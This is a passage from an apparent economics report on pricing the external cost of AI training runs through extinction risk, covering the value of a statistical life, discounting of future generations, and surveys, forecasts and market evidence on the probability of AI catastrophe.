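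Their case is strongest for pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the US $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the ten-year risk by about 1.5 in 100,000, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check even such a small effect.

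By the same arithmetic, a training run that adds one in a million to the chance of a global catastrophe ten years from now costs Americans about $646 million on the cautious assumptions. The figure rises to about $1.6 billion if each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%.

### Does a value from tiny risks apply to large ones?

The studies behind the VSL measure how people respond to small risks. According to the EPA, its regulations typically reduce a person's annual risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000. A 1% risk spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, the top of that range. If the whole 1% arrives at once, as in Jones's model, the risk is ten times that. Taken literally, the $3.4 quadrillion is the price of avoiding certain death, which the EPA says a VSL does not measure. It is also about 110 years of US GDP, more than Americans could pay.

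Wealth limits what people can pay even when the risk is well below 100%. The next table uses Jones's figures of $56,000 for annual consumption and $10 million for the value of a statistical life (VSL). It also uses his assumption that doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. The first dollar column multiplies the VSL by the risk, and the other two show the most a person would pay in total, ignoring discounting.

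| Risk removed | VSL × risk | Most a person would pay from one year's consumption | Most a person would pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $980 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 | $85,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $53,000 | $360,000 |

Simple multiplication works well for a risk of 0.01%. For a risk of 1%, it gives a value nearly three times too high if people have to pay within a year, but only slightly too high if they can spread the payments over ten years. For a risk of 10%, the value is far too high in both cases.

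Jones's results show a similar correction. A simplified version of his model, which ignores the growing pain of giving up consumption and the diminishing returns to safety spending, puts optimal safety spending at 40% of GDP instead of 15.8%. Most of the difference comes from diminishing returns. Including them in the exact equation, but counting every dollar of lost consumption as equally painful, gives about 21%.

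This problem is much less serious for a marginal external cost than for the total. One more training run presumably adds far less than 0.01% to the risk of extinction, so multiplying by the VSL is reasonable. Nobody could pay $3.4 quadrillion, but the figure can still be multiplied by a small probability.

People's ability to pay may also be the wrong limit on the cost of a risk. If people have a right not to be exposed to the risk, the relevant amount is what a developer would have to pay them to accept it. Their wealth doesn't limit that amount, and if the risk is high enough, they may refuse any sum.

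### How the value of life changes with income

The table depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Economists call this curvature and write it as θ. Lashkari argues that evidence on the VSL restricts what θ can be, because the two are linked:

income elasticity of the VSL = θ + 1 / (VSL ÷ consumption)

The income elasticity is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Lashkari cites studies that estimate it at between 0.5 and 1. He takes the ratio of VSL to consumption from an earlier Jones paper (2024) on the tradeoff between faster growth from AI and the risk of extinction. That ratio uses the value of a single year of life, about $250,000, or six times annual consumption. Subtracting 1/6 from the elasticity leaves a θ of about 0.3 to 0.8.

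Jones's 2025 paper assumes a θ of 2. By Lashkari's formula, a person whose income rises by 10% would then value safety over 20% more, at least twice the response in the studies. The mismatch has little effect on the 2025 result, because the paper sets the value of life directly and uses θ only to calculate how much welfare people lose by giving up consumption. Solving Jones's equation again with a θ between 0.3 and 0.8 gives an optimum of 18 to 20% of GDP, somewhat above his 15.8%.

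Curvature has a much larger effect in the 2024 paper. Lashkari calculates that a society following the paper's rule should stop using AI once a year of life is worth about ten times annual consumption. The ratio starts at six, and if the value of life rises no faster than income, it never reaches ten and the society never stops using AI.

Dividing the US value by six to get the world figure assumes an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, a person with the average world income would have a VSL of about $4.1 million instead of $1.7 million, and the world total would be about $33 quadrillion instead of $14 quadrillion.

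### Everyone dying at once

The EPA (2024) says in its guidelines for economic analyses that a VSL would ideally come from the people a policy affects and reflect the type of risk they face. Agencies rarely have the time or money to produce such estimates, so they use existing ones. For extinction, that means using estimates based on workers who accepted a small chance of dying while the rest of humanity survived.

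Some evidence suggests that the borrowed value is too low. The EPA notes that people may pay more to avoid cancer than to avoid a fatal accident, partly because they dread it, and that they often pay more for measures that also protect others. Shulman and Thornley suggest that death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic deserves a similar premium.

Some considerations point the other way. A worker who asks for extra pay to do a dangerous job may be thinking partly of the family they would leave behind, and extinction leaves no bereaved family. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. Wage studies cannot settle this question, because no job carries a risk that everyone else will die too.

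He also mentions catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of economic and political power. An analyst who adds up only statistical lives would put their cost at zero.

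## How do future generations and discounting change the figure?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent later generations from existing. The $82 quadrillion total for the world includes only the deaths. Counting later generations could leave that figure unchanged, triple it or multiply it by more than a million. The result depends on whether preventing future lives is a loss, how many there would have been, and how heavily the analyst discounts them.

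### Is it a loss if people never exist?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, describes two positions that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished in 1984. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing in total, so an extra happy life is a gain. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having been conceived.

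On a strict person-affecting view, the damage figure stays about the same. A forum post, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts years of life instead of deaths. It assumes 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so they would lose 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion years in total. At $250,000 per year of life, the value in Jones's earlier paper on AI and growth, the loss is about $62 quadrillion.

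On the total view, the damage also includes every worthwhile life that would have followed. Alexandrie and Eden illustrate this in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* with a comparison from Parfit. Suppose one catastrophe kills 99% of humanity and another kills everyone. If only the living count, the first costs $81 quadrillion and the second $82 quadrillion. If future people count too, losing the last 1% is by far the greater part of the damage, because everyone to come would descend from them. An analyst who holds the total view therefore needs separate probabilities for extinction and for catastrophes that leave survivors.

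Both views have implausible consequences. The total view implies that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. The person-affecting view has trouble counting environmental damage as a harm, because a big change in energy policy also changes who meets whom and which children they have. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed under the other policy, so almost nobody is worse off because of the policy that was chosen. Taken strictly, the view would remove most of the later damage from the social cost of carbon.

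The total view also affects the everyday term of the calculation. Alexandrie and Eden grant, for the sake of argument, that value rises with the number of good lives and that most of those lives lie in the far future. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a forum summary of their chapter, calls these premises "generalized totalism" and "astronomical stakes". They argue that preventing extinction is still not special, because in standard population models other measures, such as saving lives today, can also raise the population permanently. An analyst who counts unborn people in the catastrophe term should therefore ask whether everyday deaths also have lasting effects on population.

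### Published values for the lost future

Jones makes a modest allowance for future generations by including as many future people as are alive today. He values each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining life, because a newborn has about twice as long to live as a 40-year-old. He says this triples the value at stake. Optimal safety spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across his simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%.

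When the value at stake triples, optimal spending on safety rises by less than a factor of three, because each extra dollar buys less safety and is a greater sacrifice. The catastrophe term in a training run's external cost does triple, because it is proportional to the value at stake. Solving Jones's equation for larger future populations gives optimal spending of about half of GDP when future people outnumber the living ten to one, and over 80% when the ratio is a thousand to one.

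The American judge Richard Posner reached a far lower figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, explains that this figure counts 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each. Posner accepted the usual VSL of a few million dollars but cut it a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Parson finds none of the reasons for the cut persuasive. The cut also has the odd result that a smaller asteroid strike killing 1.5 billion people costs five times as much as extinction, because the strike is more likely and Posner therefore values those lives at $2 million each. According to Parson, conventional values would raise the $600 trillion by a factor of 40 to 100, to between $24 quadrillion and $60 quadrillion.

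Posner also came close to calculating a marginal external cost. He considered a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that, on a hypothesis most physicists reject, could set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of this each year and discounted ten years of operation at 3%. The expected harm was about $500 million, enough to turn the project's $400 million net benefit into a $100 million loss. Parson shows that this result is very sensitive to the assumptions. With another team's upper bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the expected harm falls to $10 million and the collider is worth running. A conventional value of life would raise the harm again, to between $400 million and $1 billion.

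Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost of saving future life by preventing asteroid impacts. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, or 16 quadrillion years of life. A $20 billion defence system that cut the risk of extinction by one in two million would then save 8 billion of those years in expectation, at $2.50 each.

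Other counts of future people are larger still. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) cites an estimate of 3 quadrillion births over the next 50 million years. If each life is valued at $50,000, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, and by one calculation it would make sense to spend $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world economy. The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom also give large counts. Ord writes of trillions of future people. Bostrom gets at least 10^16 future lives if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, and 10^52 if civilisation spreads through space and runs simulated human minds on computers.

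| Whose lives count | Value per life | Cost of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Posner: 6 billion people, doubled for the future | $50,000 | $0.6 quadrillion |
| 8.2 billion people now alive | $10 million | $82 quadrillion |
| The same, tripled as in Jones's case | – | $246 quadrillion |
| 1 trillion future people | $10 million | $10,000 quadrillion |
| 3 quadrillion future people | $50,000 | $150,000 quadrillion |
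| Bostrom's 10^16 future people | $10 million | $100 million quadrillion |

Bostrom gave the 10^52 figure a 1% chance of being right. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His numbers give a multiple of 10^21, so the published multiple is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error makes no practical difference, because either multiple would outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

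### Discounting lives and discounting money

None of the values in the table discounts future lives over time. Economists have two main reasons for discounting, and a standard formula, the Ramsey rule, adds them together:

discount rate on money = ρ + θ × g

Here ρ (rho) is pure time preference, the rate at which a person's wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. The other part, θ × g, is the discount for growth. If consumption grows at rate g, future people will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The curvature in Jones's model, θ, measures how much less. With θ at 2 and growth at 1.5% a year, the growth part is 3%. Alexandrie and Eden point out that an analyst can set ρ to zero and still discount future consumption because future people will be richer.

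The growth term, θ × g, makes sense for a lost harvest but mostly cancels out for a lost life, because people will pay more for safety as their income rises. In the formula Lashkari uses, this amount rises almost exactly fast enough to offset θ × g. The discount rate on lives is then close to ρ, so the result depends mostly on the choice of ρ.

For example, suppose the population stays at 8 billion and people live to 80, so that 100 million people are born each year. The table shows how many births this amounts to in present value.

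| Humanity lasts another | No discounting | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100 billion | 63 billion | 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 100 trillion | 100 billion | 5 billion |
| 1 billion years | 100 quadrillion | 100 billion | 5 billion |

At a 2% discount rate, the total is the same whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion, because the next century contributes about 86% of it. Future generations add $50 quadrillion to the $82 quadrillion for people alive today. At a 0.1% rate, they could add as much as $1,000 quadrillion. A training run that raises the risk of extinction by one in a million would have an expected cost of $82 billion if only people alive today count, $132 billion if future generations are included at the 2% rate, and up to about $1.1 trillion at the 0.1% rate.

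Many philosophers, and some economists, think ρ should be zero or nearly so, because the date of a person's birth has no bearing on how much their life matters. The Australian Treasury lecture illustrates this by applying a 5% rate to lives, which would make Christopher Columbus count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. Even at 2%, one life now would count for about 20,000 lives in 500 years. Defenders of a positive ρ usually argue that people are impatient and that public policy should reflect their preferences. But people's impatience when saving for themselves is weak evidence of how they would weigh their lives against a stranger's.

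A better reason for discounting is that future generations may never exist. According to the Treasury lecture, Ord puts the chance of human extinction over the coming century at 1 in 6. If the risk stayed that high in every later century, it would act like a discount rate of about 0.18% a year, and the 100 million births a year would add up to a discounted total of about 55 billion people, roughly seven times the number now alive. The astronomical figures therefore require both a low ρ and an extinction risk that falls sharply at some point and stays low. A person who expects extreme risk to continue indefinitely should value the future much less.

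### The dismal theorem

The expected loss may be infinite. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman derived this result, which he called the dismal theorem, from two assumptions. The first is a standard utility function in which the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The second is that the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that as outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than their harm grows. Weitzman argued that analysts should expect fat tails for an unprecedented risk, because a short record can't show how widely the possible outcomes vary.

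Suppose, as in Jones's model, that halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that future consumption will be half of today's, and that each further halving is a third as likely as the one before. The value today of guaranteeing people one extra dollar in that future is the sum, over these cases, of each case's probability times the dollar's value in it. The 1% case adds 0.01 × 4, or 4 cents. The case where consumption falls to a quarter of today's adds 5 cents, and the case where it falls to an eighth adds 7. Each term is a third larger than the last, so the sum grows without limit. The guaranteed dollar is worth $2 if the analyst stops after 10 halvings, $38 after 20, and about $670 after 30. With a thinner tail, in which each halving is a fifth as likely as the last, the sum converges to 20 cents.

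In the fat-tailed case, the answer depends almost entirely on the limit the analyst chooses. Weitzman suggested one related to the value of a statistical life and found that the result was very sensitive to it.

In the best-known reply, William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued that the theorem holds only under special assumptions and fails if the value of an extra dollar has any ceiling. Halving an American's consumption of $56,000 a year ten times leaves $55, and halving it twenty times leaves about five cents. Nobody could survive on either amount, so there is no evidence about how much a dollar is worth at those levels. Nordhaus also pointed out that society does not act as if every small chance of catastrophe had unlimited cost, since it spends only modest sums on asteroid defence, for instance.

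His reply removes the infinite loss, but a finite figure can still depend heavily on an arbitrary ceiling. For extinction, the natural ceiling is the value of humanity's survival, so the analyst must again choose between $82 quadrillion and $100 million quadrillion. Jones avoids the problem by assigning a fixed value to survival. According to the Treasury lecture, Jones's case for large safety spending does not rely on Weitzman's theorem.

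### Several catastrophes at once

Society also faces pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that society can go badly wrong if it values each threat separately and pays to remove any whose removal costs less than people would give up to be rid of it.

Suppose there are ten threats. People would give up 10% of their consumption permanently to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 8%. Taken one at a time, all ten pass the test. But in Martin and Pindyck's model, with θ at 2, the gain from removing n of them depends on

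(1 + 0.111 × n) × 0.92^n

The first bracket measures the benefit of facing fewer threats, and 0.92^n is the share of consumption left after paying to remove n of them. The product is 1 if society removes no threats and peaks at 1.04 if it removes three. Removing all ten lowers it to 0.92, which leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. They would give up at most 53% of their consumption to remove all ten, but doing so would cost 57%.

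A single training run adds so little risk that paying to avoid it would not make society noticeably poorer. Other threats to humanity still affect the estimate, because surviving AI is worth less if a pandemic is likely to end humanity soon afterwards. Jones notes that his model could include such risks by lowering the weight on the future. The loss assigned to catastrophe in a social cost of AI therefore depends partly on the state of biosecurity and nuclear arms control.

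### Can a democratic government use the larger figures?

Shulman and Thornley argue against basing policy on the value of future lives, because such a policy would do too much to reduce risk. Suppose a training run adds one in a trillion to the risk of extinction, an increase too small for anyone to detect. If only people alive today count, the expected cost is $82,000. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives and no discounting, it is $100 billion.

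Shulman and Thornley list what a government might do if it took such values seriously. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for such schemes, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people alive now of new cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject such a policy, and that there are clear moral objections to imposing it on them anyway.

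Shulman and Thornley object to Matheny's approach for a related reason. He counts all future life and then judges the cost per year of life against standards from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that most citizens would find the spending unacceptable if governments funded everything that passed this test.

An alternative proposal is for governments to value benefits to future generations by what present citizens are willing to pay for them. There is some precedent for this in US agencies. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for wheelchair users to have access. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on goods that mainly help later generations, such as refuges for survivors of a catastrophe.

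The $5 is only an illustration, but it suggests how little this method might add to the damage figure. Over ten years, it comes to $16.5 billion. If that were the most people would pay on behalf of future generations to cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, the implied value of those generations would be $16.5 trillion, about 0.5% of the $3.4 quadrillion for Americans now alive. Willingness to pay could also change. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better.

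Shulman and Thornley also claim that their approach would sacrifice little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones add less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point. This is a reasonable argument about safety programmes, but it does not show that a charge on training runs based on present lives would deter nearly as much risk as one based on all future lives.

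The most serious objection to their position is that the people with the most to lose have no say. The Treasury lecture observes that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. Present citizens' willingness to pay is a poor measure of what those people stand to lose, just as a factory owner's concern for his neighbours is a poor measure of the harm his smoke does them. Governments already count harm to some people who can't vote. The EPA's social cost of carbon includes damage up to the year 2300, and under the Biden administration it included damage in other countries.

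However, that precedent covers people who will exist and suffer harm. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept it and still deny that extinction harms people who never exist. The precedent also does not answer Shulman and Thornley's practical objection, because voters who think a charge is far too high can elect a government that will repeal it.

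## How likely is a catastrophe, and how far can the probabilities be trusted?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, range from well under 1% to more than 50%. In a survey published in September 2026, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecaster with a strong track record gave a 0.38% chance of extinction alone by 2100. If the lives of all Americans are valued at $3.4 quadrillion, a 0.38% risk of extinction has an expected cost of about $13 trillion, and a 10% risk has one of $340 trillion. No past event can show which estimate is more accurate. These estimates also cover the total risk from AI, usually over decades, but calculating a marginal external cost requires an estimate of the risk added by one more training run or release.

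### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 AI Impacts survey about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Assuming such machines exist, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" effect, with human extinction as the example.

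A later question asked researchers more directly, without setting a date, what probability they put on advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 people answered it in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

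In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The median was 5% on most versions and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The version with the higher median counted only catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Such a catastrophe can't be more likely than the same outcome from any AI cause, so some of the difference must come from how people react to the wording.

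AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the design. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

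The mean is the right summary for calculating an expected cost if every respondent is equally likely to be correct. But a minority with very high answers pulls it up, so an analyst who trusts those respondents less should use a lower figure.

The low response rate may have biased the results, since people who fear AI may be keener to reply. When Portfolio pools the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If people with that view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be about 26%, and the median would be below 10%. A bias that large seems unlikely, because the survey's title mentions only progress in AI. The sample also probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, because these companies publish less than they used to.

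The survey answers are harder to interpret. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect them, including probability compression, the tendency to report small probabilities as larger than they are. Someone who has never had to distinguish 0.1% from 1% may write 1% or 5% for "unlikely but possible". He also quotes two critics. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that people already committed to reducing existential risk funded, worded and analysed the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks its questions focus on how much to worry at the expense of careful risk analysis.

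By contrast, when University College London asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question in the summer of 2024, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation.

Opinion may also have changed since then. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower AI development over the following five years, and 34% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

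### The forecasting tournament and later estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. The participants were AI experts, other specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Over several months, they made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds.

The table compares their answers with those in the latest AI Impacts survey. The tournament figures come from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

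| Who answered | Outcome | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians of the two tournament groups differ by a factor of eight. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They also paid participants to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

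There is some reason to prefer the superforecasters, since Narayanan and Kapoor cite past research in which trained forecasters did better than subject specialists. But the superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within months or years, and skill at predicting elections may not help in forecasting a technology that does not exist yet. Most participants also gave their 2022 answers before seeing ChatGPT, let alone the systems of 2026.

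The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, and checks their accuracy as events unfold. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg column. The column concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high. A probability for this event must be multiplied by a smaller loss than extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 10% of humanity would be a loss of $8.2 quadrillion, a tenth of the $82 quadrillion for everyone.

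Several prominent researchers have given higher figures, some for much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

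These people know the technology well, but they are not a representative sample. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found interviewees through its contacts and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

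Language models do not provide an independent estimate either. Kauk asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the explanations. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls.

### Estimates from past events

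A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to a possible future event to indicate how likely it is. Insurers use past accidents among similar drivers. For asteroids, scientists count thousands of small impacts, extrapolate to large ones, and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture.

Researchers have tried a similar method for wars. The chance that a war kills at least D people roughly follows a power law:

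P(deaths ≥ D) ∝ D^(−1.6)

A war with ten times as many deaths is then about 40 times less likely. Suppose a war that kills at least 10 million people starts in one year out of a hundred. A war that kills all 8 billion people would cause 800 times as many deaths and be about 44,000 times less likely, so its annual chance would be about 1 in 4 million.

Vasco Grilo, who writes on catastrophic risk, believes the tail falls faster than a power law at very high death tolls. His starting estimate for extinction through war is 6 × 10^−14 a year, or 1 in 16 trillion, which is over three million times lower than the power-law result. The two calculations give largely similar results for wars that have happened and differ only for wars larger than any on record, where there are no data.

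If AI were as dangerous as Grilo estimates war to be, the risk of extinction by 2100 would be about five in a trillion, and the expected loss of American lives would be worth roughly $16,000. But this comparison applies only if an AI catastrophe would work like a war between humans, who usually stop fighting long before everyone is dead.

It is also hard to be confident in such a tiny figure. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that wars are the wrong comparison and that, if they are, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then 1 in 100,000, about two million times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the method is wrong.

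Other reference classes give different estimates. Humanity has survived for at least 200,000 years, and it almost certainly would not have if natural causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending it each year. That record is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but it covers almost no time with advanced AI. Using the extinctions of other animals after humans arrived as the reference class would suggest a much higher risk.

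### Interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might reveal what they believe about the risk. However, the price of a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100 would reveal little. An ordinary government bond also pays only if someone is alive to collect, so the two should trade at about the same price whatever the risk. A bet on extinction would be worthless because the winner could never spend the money.

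The risk can still affect the price of money now compared with money later. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and lenders would demand higher interest. Adding this to the Ramsey rule gives approximately:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × g + h

where h is the yearly chance of extinction, and the other terms are impatience and the discount for growth. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that very powerful AI should raise long-term rates whether it goes well or badly. Explosive growth would raise g, and a threat to human survival would raise h. Long-term real rates were low, so they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome in the next few decades.

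That is some evidence against high risk in the near future, but it can't settle the dispute between superforecasters and experts. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% risk would add 0.005 percentage points to interest rates, and the AI experts' 3% would add 0.04 points. Yields often move by more than either amount in a day. Hubinger's 10% risk within ten years would add about one point, which should be visible if most investors shared his view.

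Even a clear movement in rates would be hard to interpret. Investors who fear a survivable disaster may buy safe government bonds, which pushes yields down. In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have come to expect slower growth in consumption, or to see less chance of extreme outcomes, whether extinction or abundance.

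An event study at least compares prices before and after a particular release, which is close to what estimating a marginal cost requires. But a release that raised the chance of extinction over the next ten years by one in a million would add only 0.00001 percentage points to yields, which is too little to detect. An investor who noticed the danger would also have little reason to trade on it, because the trade pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the profits.

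### The argument that the probabilities are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable model, or a record of good forecasts. They think none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

No past case resembles the loss of control over a superhuman AI, and there is no reliable model of it either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind those estimates much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

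A forecaster's good track record is only weak evidence that their estimates of rare risks are accurate, because the penalties for exaggerating such risks are tiny under ordinary scoring rules. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one scored higher under one standard rule, and about a trillion under another.

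Those numbers are so large partly because each forecaster gets different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, including roughly 1,000 about events with a chance below 1%. That is still far more than anyone has answered. Such a test would also show only whether a forecaster can recognise risks below 1 in 100, not whether she can distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

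Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Later forecasters then anchor on the published medians. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but they set that possibility aside because advocates of restrictive policies rely on high estimates and so have to defend them.

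Some people who think the risk is serious accept part of this criticism. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, objecting that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. A forecast of 10% within ten years does not meet that standard on its own, since both extinction and survival are consistent with it.

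### Can policy do without them?

A government that leaves extinction out of a cost-benefit analysis in effect sets its probability at zero. A US court rejected the same treatment of carbon emissions in 2008. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh accepts that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction as an insurer would, but argues that dropping cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to consider how much people stand to lose.

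Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't claim that the risk is zero, want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

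The deeper disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a developer that goes ahead also relies on a disputed belief that the danger is small enough, and it exposes people who never agreed to take the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a further argument for why restricting developers infringes freedom but imposing risks on everyone else does not.

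A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to decide on a policy. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the extinction risk from AI. If only American lives count, the rule is worth having when the total risk exceeds 0.03%. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, its benefit is about $130 billion, so someone who accepts that figure and someone who believes the risk is 10% can both support the rule. A person who applies Grilo's estimate for war would put the benefit at about $160 and reject the rule. The example also assumes that the rule removes 1% of the risk, which is as hard to check as the total risk.

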